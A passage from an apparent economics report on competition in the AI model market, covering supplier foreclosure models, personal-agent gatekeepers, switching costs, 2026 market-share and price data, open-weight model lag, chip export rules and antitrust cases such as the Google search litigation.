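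The firms that buy AI in this model break even, so the model cannot show how many of them survive. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, let that number vary. Their AI supplier is a foreign monopolist that charges each firm an access fee and a price for use. Firms can enter freely, and for a given national income, doubling each firm's fixed costs halves the number of firms. If starting a business costs $50,000, adding a $50,000 access fee means half as many firms can survive. All the firms in the model are alike, but in practice a flat fee would most burden those with the fewest sales.

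Firms can go back to human workers, which limits the usage fee and the access fee together. Suppose human labour costs $30 per unit of output, and a firm loses 3% of its sales for every 1% it adds to its price. Without an access fee, firms would pay up to $30 per unit for the AI that replaces this labour. If the access fee equalled all their other fixed costs, they would pay only about $21. The limit also falls as more firms adopt AI, because displaced workers become cheaper to hire. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges as much as this limit allows, and that if a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. They assume the fees leave the country, so the national loss would be smaller in a country whose residents owned the AI company.

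### Squeezing a customer without raising the price

AI suppliers often compete with their own customers. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its models to companies whose products compete with ChatGPT. *AI Neutrality* (2026) calls this an inherent conflict of interest and recommends a neutrality rule modelled on early proposals for broadband.

A small company might sell a legal research tool built on the model of a supplier that has its own legal tool. The supplier could answer the small company's requests more slowly than those from its own tool, or limit how many the company can send in an hour. It could put a new model into its own tool in January and withhold it from the small company until July. It could also watch which of the small company's features were popular and copy them. The small company would notice a price rise, but it would struggle to tell whether slow responses were deliberate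 or caused by a busy data centre.

A supplier that harms a paying customer also loses fees, though. Suppose the rival tool has 1,000 users and pays the supplier $3 a month for each, while the supplier makes $20 a month on each user of its own tool. If the supplier slows the rival down, 100 users leave and 40 of them move to the supplier's tool. The supplier gains $800 a month and loses $300 in fees, so it comes out $500 ahead. But if the rival responds by switching to another supplier's model, the first supplier loses all $3,000 in monthly fees. If the chance of that is more than one in seven, slowing the rival down would lose the supplier money on average.

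A monopolist that could charge every customer the full value of its AI would have little reason to foreclose a rival that buys from it, because it could take the rival's profit through the price. Foreclosure becomes more tempting when a contract, a regulator or competition keeps that price low.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formal model. One supplier sells access to its model and also has an application of its own. Its rivals are identical and depend on its service. Customers choose between applications by quality and price, with some randomness for personal taste. The supplier gives its rivals worse service than it gives itself if

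αm·s₀(1 − s₀ + s) > pρη/q.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the AI service |
| m | Supplier's profit margin on its own application |
| s₀ and s | Market shares of the supplier's application and of each rival |
| p | Fee that each rival pays for access |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters or stays |
| η | Percentage fall in that probability when the service gets 1% worse |
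| q | Quality of service that rivals receive |

The left side is what the supplier gains by attracting customers to its own application, and the right side is the income it loses when poor service drives rivals away. Foreclosure is therefore most likely when the supplier's own application is very profitable, access fees are low and rivals have no alternative supplier.

Competition between AI suppliers has two opposing effects. It lowers p, so a lost customer costs the supplier less, but it raises η, because customers can leave more easily. The model contains only one supplier, so it cannot show which effect is larger. Besanson defends this choice on the grounds that a customer may depend on a single supplier even in a market with several, for instance if it has built its product around one model's features. However, η combines rivals that close down, rivals that switch suppliers and rivals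 that move only part of their work, and these outcomes are very different for a small firm. The access fee is also a flat sum per rival, so the supplier loses nothing when a rival shrinks but stays. Real suppliers commonly charge by use, so they would lose revenue in that case.

Besanson extends the model to a supplier that is "open early, closed late". It treats everyone equally until they have built products on its AI, then lets the service deteriorate. If switching would cost a customer $50,000, the supplier can reduce the service's value to that customer by almost $50,000 before the customer leaves. Some founders will foresee this and never start. In another extension, an assistant sends its users to the supplier's own tools, more often when users pay little attention.

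A supplier can also keep its best model for chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about twelve partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong at cybersecurity, while its ordinary customers got the weaker Opus 4.7. Besanson accepts that safety can justify such a restriction and notes that Anthropic had published its reasons, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promised wider release once safeguards were ready. A small security firm outside the group would be at the same disadvantage whatever Anthropic's motive.

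Besanson also estimates how much worse a supplier would serve rivals than its own application, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports gaps of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These gaps do not follow from the model. With his baseline values, Google would choose a service level of at most 0.08 for its own application and at least 0.15 for its rivals, whatever their market shares, so it would serve its rivals better than itself. The same is true of OpenAI. The condition is still a good guide to what investigators should look for, but the ranking of companies depends on Besanson's judgement.

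Besanson's discussion of Anthropic is more useful because it separates two markets. Businesses and developers provided about 80% of the company's revenue, so it had little reason to drive them away for the sake of its consumer chatbot. But in programming tools, its Claude Code had 54% of the market and competed with products such as Cursor that are built on Anthropic's models. As of April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence of favouritism in the programming tools market. Developers had complained that Opus 4.6 got worse before its successor came out, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and an ordinary chip shortage could have looked the same to outsiders.

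The model leads to six predictions that researchers could test:

- The gap in service between a supplier's own applications and its customers' is larger at companies that own more competing products.
- Assistants favour their owner's tools more when nobody can easily check.
- Service to customers gets relatively worse once switching has become expensive.
- The harm is greatest in applications that depend most on the quality of the model.
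- Restricted access to the best models divides customers into two distinct groups, one with much more capable AI than the other.
- Differences in access to models last longer than differences in speed.

Besanson proposes testing for slow service by sending identical requests through a supplier's own application and through the service it sells to developers, at the same time of day and over several months. The comparison is imperfect because the supplier's application may store earlier answers or add hidden instructions. But if the gap in speed widened just after many customers had become locked in, differences in design alone would be hard to accept as the explanation.

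### Who owns the data centres and the customers

A supplier that treats everyone fairly may still own things that a newcomer can't do without. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj follow the economist David Teece in calling these complementary assets, the things besides an invention that a firm needs to make money from it. In AI they include computing power to train models and serve users, training data, feedback from users, safety expertise and influence over the tests buyers use to compare models.

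Azoulay and colleagues argued in 2024 that patents and secrecy would not keep innovative firms out for long, but that incumbents would stay in control through assets such as brands and distribution. Newcomers would be left to build applications on other companies' models, much as developers make apps for Apple's and Google's phones. The paper's example is synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate through their brands and distribution more than twenty years after patents on their formulations expired. By the same reasoning, a firm that gets a good model for free still needs a data centre to run it on and customers to sell to.

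This looks too pessimistic as a prediction about AI developers. Goldstein and Salib point out that in 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had plenty of money and computing power, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Both took investment from large technology companies, so they did need the incumbents' assets, but they could get them because several incumbents were willing to back a rival to Google.

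A tax adviser or a furniture maker doesn't want to train a model, so building on another company's AI is fine for them as long as the terms are good. The asset they are most likely to lack is access to customers, and personal AI agents could leave fewer companies in control of that access.

Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, sets out this concern, drawing on *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Since mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents for consumers. Colville thinks these companies want one agent to replace the dozens of apps and websites people use to buy groceries, book holidays and read the news. Whoever runs the agent could then charge sellers high commissions, recommend the firms that pay most, or use personal data to work out the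 most that each shopper would pay.

A potter who sells a mug for $50 and spends $45 making it earns $5. If AI saves the potter $5 on design and bookkeeping, the profit doubles to $10. But if an AI shopping agent charges a 15% commission on the sale, it takes $7.50 and leaves the potter $2.50, less than the potter earned before using AI. The potter could refuse to pay unless most buyers now shop through the agent.

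Colville accepts that the risks are lower if people can easily change agents, but argues that existing products will make switching difficult. He lists 29 Google products around its Gemini assistant, from Gmail to Maps, and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. An agent that already has someone's calendar, messages and payment details is more convenient than one that starts with nothing.

The danger to sellers may be greater than Colville's concession implies. Suppose there are five agents and each shopper uses only one. The agents compete hard for shoppers, but each is the only route to its own users, so a seller who wants to reach everyone has to accept all five sets of terms. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The agents have less power over sellers if sellers can charge less through agents with lower commissions and shoppers notice the difference. An agent's owner could prevent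 that by forbidding sellers to offer lower prices elsewhere.

An agent that looks for good unknown sellers would still help small firms. Shoppers are more likely to get such an agent if they pay for it than if it is funded by commissions, though its owner could charge shoppers and collect commissions too.

### Switching suppliers and using open-weight models

The usual reply to fears of dependence is that customers can easily switch models and that open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. Suppose the best AI does work worth $30 an hour, and an open-weight model that costs $2 an hour to run does work worth $24. The open model leaves its user $22 an hour better off, so the owner of the best AI can charge at most $8 an hour before customers switch, even though no other company has an equally good model. The open model also limits how far a supplier can let its service deteriorate.

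The limit disappears if the open model's mistakes make its work worthless, because the only alternative is then a person at $30. The limit also depends on somebody continuing to release good open models, and on the buyer being able to rent machines to run them from a company other than the supplier it wants to leave.

Switching costs also let a supplier charge more. To switch, a firm may have to rewrite its instructions, test its product again and move its records. If this costs $20,000 and the firm uses 5,000 hours of AI a year, its supplier can charge up to $4 an hour more than a rival before switching pays for itself within a year. If the firm looks three years ahead, the premium falls to $1.33. A firm that uses only 500 hours a year might have a simpler product that costs $5,000 to move, but that is $10 an hour over one year. Small users can therefore be more tightly tied to a supplier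 than large ones, even when their total switching cost is lower.

Besanson notes that software can now send requests to whichever model a company prefers, which makes switching suppliers easier. This software works best for routine requests. It helps less if a product relies on one model's special features, or if an agent has spent a year learning how the business works and the owner cannot transfer what it has learned. A founder can reduce the risk by testing a second model from the start and keeping the company's records outside the supplier's system, but this takes time that a one-person company may not have.

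### Four companies with thin margins

Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which buyers of AI do well. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at margins of about 1%. They have automated about 6% of the economy, and world output has grown by 10% a year, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Because AI's financiers earn poor returns while everyone else gets cheap AI, Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality might fall.

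The arithmetic is slightly off. Growth of 10% a year turns $110 trillion into $672 trillion after 19 years, and into about $740 trillion after the 20 years they mention. The lower figure is 6.1 times today's output, not quite the "nearly septuple" they describe. This does not affect the argument. Four companies with $10 trillion each in revenue would together take in the equivalent of 6% of world output, and their combined profit of $400 billion would equal only 0.06%.

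The profit margin, which Goldstein and Salib assume, matters far more. If the companies kept 30% of the same revenue, they would earn $12 trillion a year, or 1.8% of world output. The 1% figure holds only if rivals stay close enough for customers to switch, even when AI does a large part of the world's work.

Thin margins for the AI companies would not guarantee a low price, either. In the scenario they spend $39.6 trillion a year, much of it presumably on chips, electricity and data centres. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as ASML or TSMC, could take the gains. If half of that spending were profit for such suppliers, they would make almost $20 trillion, about fifty times what the four AI companies earned together. Small firms would then be paying a monopoly price for AI even though the companies selling it to them had thin margins.

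## Market data: how many firms compete at the frontier, and at what prices

Goldstein and Salib had to assume a profit margin for AI companies in 2045. Actual prices, sales and test scores for 2026 show whether the leading developers are pulling away from the rest and how much extra customers will pay for the best model.

### Who has had the best model

The leading firm changes often. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score from December 2024 until 31 March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 16 days later. Gemini may not have been ahead even for those 16 days, because the margin of error on its score overlaps those of o1 and o3.

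Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that insiders almost all agreed Anthropic had pulled ahead by early 2026 in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then caught up with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and by spring there was no clear leader.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it on 3 December 2026. Two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, were each the first public closed model to reach a certain score, so each must have been the best closed model on the day it came out. Other companies may have led in between. Anthropic had a strong six months, but this is far from the lasting control that American courts mean by monopoly power.

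The number of firms competing at the frontier depends on the criteria used. Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model now costs, but argues that three of them (Meta, xAI and Google) have had little success for their money. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial sellers of closed models. It looks too early to dismiss Google. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 55. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot, was about to let anyone download the model.

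### Who gets the customers' money

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published the most detailed sales figures in *2026* (2026), its report on business spending. The table gives the report's figures for developers' shares of what businesses spend on API access, which lets their own software use a developer's models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of these percentage shares.

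| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |
| Index | 2,770 to 2,914 | 4,067 to 4,092 |
| Equivalent number of equal firms | about 3.5 | about 2.5 |

For 2026 the three named companies contribute 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067. The remaining 5% adds 25 points if one firm holds all of it, and almost nothing if many small firms share it. The total is more than twice the level that US agencies call highly concentrated. The market lost the equivalent of one competitor in a year. The total is far above the figure of about 1,150 that Akimitsu calculated for frontier models, because Menlo's data count money rather than use.

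Other ways of counting change even the order of the companies. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic only 11%. Even if one firm held the remaining 32%, the index for that market would be only about 2,800.

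Ramp, a financial technology company, tracks what businesses pay AI companies through its payment cards and invoices. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) reports that, in Ramp's August figures, 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic, 39.7% paid OpenAI and 4.0% paid xAI. These percentages cannot go into a concentration index because one business may pay several suppliers, which is itself a sign of competition. Later that month, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) explained that analysts relied on such data because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was then listed or published its accounts.

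Only rough counts of consumer use are available. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users, while PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) gives the Gemini app more than a billion monthly users. We can't calculate market shares from these numbers, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once, and many people use both. But they do show that OpenAI has a very large rival for consumers.

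Anthropic appears to have some power over its prices. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts once customers have used up what they bought, and OpenAI taking a softer one to win them over. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought but 11.4% of their spending. (A token is about a word or part of one, and developers charge by the million.) OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of tokens and 23% of spending, so a Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as a Sol token. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic still took in more than any competitor in July. A firm with no market power could not charge that much more and still lead in revenue, but firms in ordinary competition also charge more for better products.

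### Two prices that move in opposite directions

The leading American developers have been cutting the cost of a given level of AI ability about tenfold a year, according to Second Thoughts. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 next year and $1 the year after.

The best AI has meanwhile become more expensive. For the first few years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, top models were free or cost at most $20 a month. The Second Thoughts essay describes paying Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each by spring 2026, when some engineers were spending hundreds of dollars a day on fleets of coding agents. It predicts that $20 will buy the same abilities a year later, but that its writer will by then be spending more on something better.

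The price of a given level of AI ability falls because developers find more efficient methods, chips improve and competitors release models that do the same work. At the frontier, few rivals can undercut the leader, and each new model can do jobs that no earlier one could, so its developer can set the price by what those jobs are worth. The best models also use more computing power per request because they do more work.

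Average prices mix the two movements together:

| Average price per million tokens | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models bought by businesses | $0.45 (2025) | $0.13 (2026) |
| Agents on OpenRouter | $1.00 (early January 2026) | $0.12 (early November 2026) |
| People on OpenRouter | $0.82 (early January 2026) | $0.41 (early November 2026) |

The first row is Menlo's estimate, as reported in 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026). The other rows come from OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). OpenRouter gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through one connection. The average price of all its paid tokens fell by 84% between early January and late November.

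Much of that fall came from changes in what people bought. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year. Agents also reread their own work repeatedly, and cached text costs about an eighth as much to read as new text. The average price a buyer pays could therefore fall even if no model became cheaper.

A firm's AI bill can rise while token prices fall, because agents use more tokens per request than people do. In October the average request from an agent used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. At the November prices in the table, the agent's request cost about 1 cent and the person's about a seventh of a cent. A founder who replaces a chatbot with an agent will pay more per request, though the agent may do work that would otherwise need an employee.

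### How far behind are the open-weight models?

How much open-weight models limit a leader's prices depends on how far behind they are. Raschka measured a model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka measured Ergo's six-month lag two days after Ergo's release, so nearly all of it reflects a real difference in ability. Counting from the release of the weights also overstates Moonshot's lag as a competitor for paying customers, because it had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind.

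Using its own index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months from January 2026. Its earlier estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was three months in October 2025. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports Epoch AI's October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier.

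The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found two slightly older open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap differs widely between public and private ones.

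| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, general index, Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average | 4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

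The last two rows probably explain some of the disagreement. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and developers can concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure. On standard coding benchmarks, GLM-5.2 seemed to rank between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, a US government testing centre, wrote a software engineering test that had not leaked into training data, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than the older Opus 4.6. Second Thoughts suspects, for similar reasons, that Chinese models are really about eight months behind.

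A single release can also change the measured lag considerably. Based on Artificial Analysis's scores, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, but only 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Whether open models appear to be catching up can therefore depend on the dates chosen.

A time lag is a poor measure of how much a customer would lose by using the cheaper model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index when the leader had 368. On Artificial Analysis's other index it was three points behind the leader in October, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind in early December. Unless Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the meantime, the closed leaders gained eight or nine points on Kimi in about six weeks.

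Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, which means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the closed model can finish half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, the open one can finish half of those that take about seven hours. A small business whose jobs take an hour loses nothing by choosing the open model.

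All these comparisons use public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose Anthropic's researchers use a new model for three months before customers can buy it. A rival that matches it three months after its release is six months behind in research tools, and a self-reinforcing lead would come from those tools. Followers have unreleased models too, but they have fewer chips to train and run them, so the published lag is best treated as a minimum estimate of the gap in research tools.

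### What it costs to stay in the race

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, collects estimates of what OpenAI spent on training:

| Model | Year of release | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 million to $5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60 million to $100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $500 million |

These figures cover only the training run. Second Thoughts estimates that developing a leading model in 2026 costs several billion dollars. Menlo estimates that, across the whole industry, companies are spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models and businesses are spending $176.8 billion a year on using AI (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*).

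Menlo presents this as good news, since each dollar spent on development brings in about $1.70 in revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive $122.7 billion of the $176.8 billion, but they must pay to run their models out of that revenue before they recover any research costs. Consumer subscriptions bring in additional revenue, which Menlo's total excludes. Still, development costs equal to 58% of business sales are high enough to keep the number of firms small.

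Computing capacity is a constraint as well as money. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, according to Second Thoughts, but demand has grown faster. Rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips had been falling and have begun to rise sharply. Anthropic has tightened its usage limits and suffered frequent outages. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of capacity. Moonshot gave the model's weights away, which let other companies serve the customers it had to turn down.

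Complete figures for each company's capacity are hard to find. Second Thoughts reports that Google has almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. Neither ranking matches the companies' ranking by sales. xAI built two very large data centres in record time but could not fully use the first, and is handing it to Anthropic.

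The chip shortage probably helps several developers survive. A company with no spare machines could not serve the extra customers that a price cut would bring, so prices can stay above running costs, as in Cournot's model. Customers pay higher prices as a result, and those with the least money are affected first. If chips became plentiful, some developers might not survive.

### Raising the money

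Anthropic has raised money easily. Grogan lists rounds of $3.5 billion in March 2025, $13 billion that September and $30 billion in February 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. The Associated Press called this the largest IPO on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The $81 billion is about four-fifths of Menlo's estimate of the industry's annual spending on model development.

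Grogan regards much of the earlier funding as circular. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which spent heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services, and Amazon then reported its stake as worth $60.6 billion, using its own assumptions. In Grogan's view, this financing partly caused the high training costs, because an investor that also sells computing power has no reason to push for lower spending. That incentive is real, but in November public investors who don't sell chips also bought Anthropic's shares, so the company's value no longer depends on Amazon's accounting.

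The offering came while AI shares were falling. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres.

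A leader that can raise $81 billion two weeks after such a fall is in little danger. Its challengers have less revenue, so they depend more on continued investment. A long slump would therefore be more likely to reduce the number of frontier developers than to weaken the largest, and it could push some of the others to merge.

### Chips and the Chinese open-weight developers

Chinese developers matter more to this market than their sales alone would suggest. Menlo estimates that 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models goes to Chinese models. Kimi has 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%, while Meta's Llama has 7%. A concentration index for these shares is about 4,125, slightly higher than for API spending as a whole.

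Moonshot cannot exploit that position as a seller of closed models could, because other companies can download Kimi and sell access to it. OpenRouter alone lists 131 companies that run models for customers. But businesses depend on Moonshot for the next version, which a new US rule could delay.

American export controls already kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese developers could rent them in data centres elsewhere, which *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) calls the remote access loophole. From 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips need a US licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say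 Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind the frontier at release. Just before the next release, Moonshot's latest model is eight months behind, so the lag averages five months. With one release a year, the lag would reach 14 months and average eight. Fewer chips would probably also make the models worse.

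If every Chinese developer stopped publishing open-weight models tomorrow, Ergo would be the best one left, about six months behind the frontier instead of three, provided that Amazon kept improving it. The wider gap would hardly matter for drafting letters or keeping accounts, but it would give the closed leaders more room to charge for harder work.

### Have models become a commodity?

Grogan argued in March 2026 that AI models have become a commodity, meaning that buyers treat every seller's product as the same, so no seller can charge more than the others. According to Grogan, open-weight models have reached frontier performance, the cost of running them is approaching zero, and training a large model no longer protects a firm from competition.

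The main evidence is DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 in reasoning for a reported training cost of less than $6 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that frontier training runs would soon cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and Grogan calls R1 a thousand times cheaper than that. But Amodei was predicting the cost of the best models of 2025 and 2026, and R1 matched a model from 2024, so the comparison supports only the undisputed point that it is cheap to match an existing model.

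Grogan's GPT-5 example is stronger. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial computing power than GPT-4.5 and improved it through later stages of training, which undermines the idea that the largest initial training run always wins. But competing at the frontier may still be expensive, because developers can spend the money on the later stages instead, and Menlo's $102.5 billion figure suggests that they have.

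Buyers' behaviour since March mostly counts against the commodity claim. Businesses pay about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. If they thought the two were interchangeable, they would switch to open models until the price gap narrowed. Open models' share of business use did rise from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, while the three leading developers' share of spending rose from 50% to 69%.

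OpenRouter's customers, who can change models easily, come closer to Grogan's picture. Open-weight models now handle more than three-quarters of their tokens. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that customers pay several times as much per token for them. Work that many models can do has become something like a commodity, but the most valuable work has not. Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

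Gahntz's four scenarios allow for this kind of mixture, and the right measurements could show which of them the market is approaching:

| Scenario | Extra price for the best model | Cost of building a competitive model | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Small | Low | New developers reach the frontier |
| Brent Crude AI | Small | High | A few very rich producers compete on price |
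| Specialized Frontiers | Large within particular fields | Low | A different company leads in each field |
| Big AI | Large | High | The same few companies lead almost everywhere |

Late 2026 looks most like the Big AI scenario, the only one that Gahntz thinks would justify the leading developers' enormous valuations. The best models command a high premium, development is very expensive, and closed models lead in cybersecurity as well as in general ability. There is some specialisation, and Second Thoughts reports that many insiders returned to OpenAI for coding and research but kept Claude for brainstorming and writing. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both general developers. The Specialized Frontiers scenario would require a firm with unusual data, such as medical or engineering data, to beat them in its own field for less money.

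The premium is the most important measurement to watch. Price per token measures it poorly, because a better model may finish a job in fewer attempts. Researchers would do better to compare the cost of a finished task, and to see what happens when an open-weight model catches up with a particular closed one. In October, Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, which scored three points higher. If customers had soon stopped paying double for those three points, that would have suggested Brent Crude AI or Generic AI, and the cost of the next competitive model would distinguish between the two. Chipmakers' profits don't help distinguish the scenarios, because Gahntz expects suppliers of chips and computing power to do well in all four.

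## The legal record: mergers, partnerships and antitrust enforcement

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95% of what businesses spend on API access. That concentration alone breaks no law in the United States or Europe, because antitrust law mostly concerns how firms gain and keep their positions.

American antitrust law has three main prohibitions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids separate firms from agreeing to restrain trade. Section 2 forbids a firm from monopolising a market by excluding rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

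A company that reached AGI first through research alone would probably break none of these rules, and it could then charge what it liked. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is lawful in itself, because the prospect of doing so encourages firms to take risks. The same decision left firms largely free to refuse to deal with their rivals, so the company could also keep its best model in-house. There are narrow exceptions. In 1985, the Court ruled against a ski company that had stopped selling a profitable joint ticket with its smaller competitor. An AI supplier that stopped selling model access to a competing application after years of profitable sales would be closer to that case than one that had never sold access.

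The company would face more antitrust risk if it signed contracts that stopped chipmakers from supplying anyone else, paid phone makers to leave out rival assistants, or bought the only competitor less than six months behind it.

European Union law also allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it from abusing that position, and the EU treaty lists unfair prices among the abuses. An AGI monopolist could therefore face a case over its prices in Europe that it would not face in America. Such cases are rare, partly because the European Commission has to show what a fair price would have been.

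The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers". The Commission presumes that a very large company is a gatekeeper if one of its services on the Act's list has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above competitors', and the Commission does not have to prove that doing so harmed anyone. The list includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no separate entry for AI models. A company that sold AGI only to businesses might fall outside the Act.

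### Google's search monopoly

The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021.

The department asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but it dropped that request in March 2025. That September Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He allowed Google to keep paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The ban covers Google's Gemini assistant as well as its search engine. In December he limited default contracts to one year. Both sides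 appealed in early 2026.

The ruling bars Google from using its search revenue to keep other assistants off phones, as it once did with rival search engines. But the remedy took almost five years, about twenty times the current lag between the best closed and open-weight models. Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets.

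Authorities can act faster if they don't wait for a final judgment. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers within weeks.

### Stakes in AI developers

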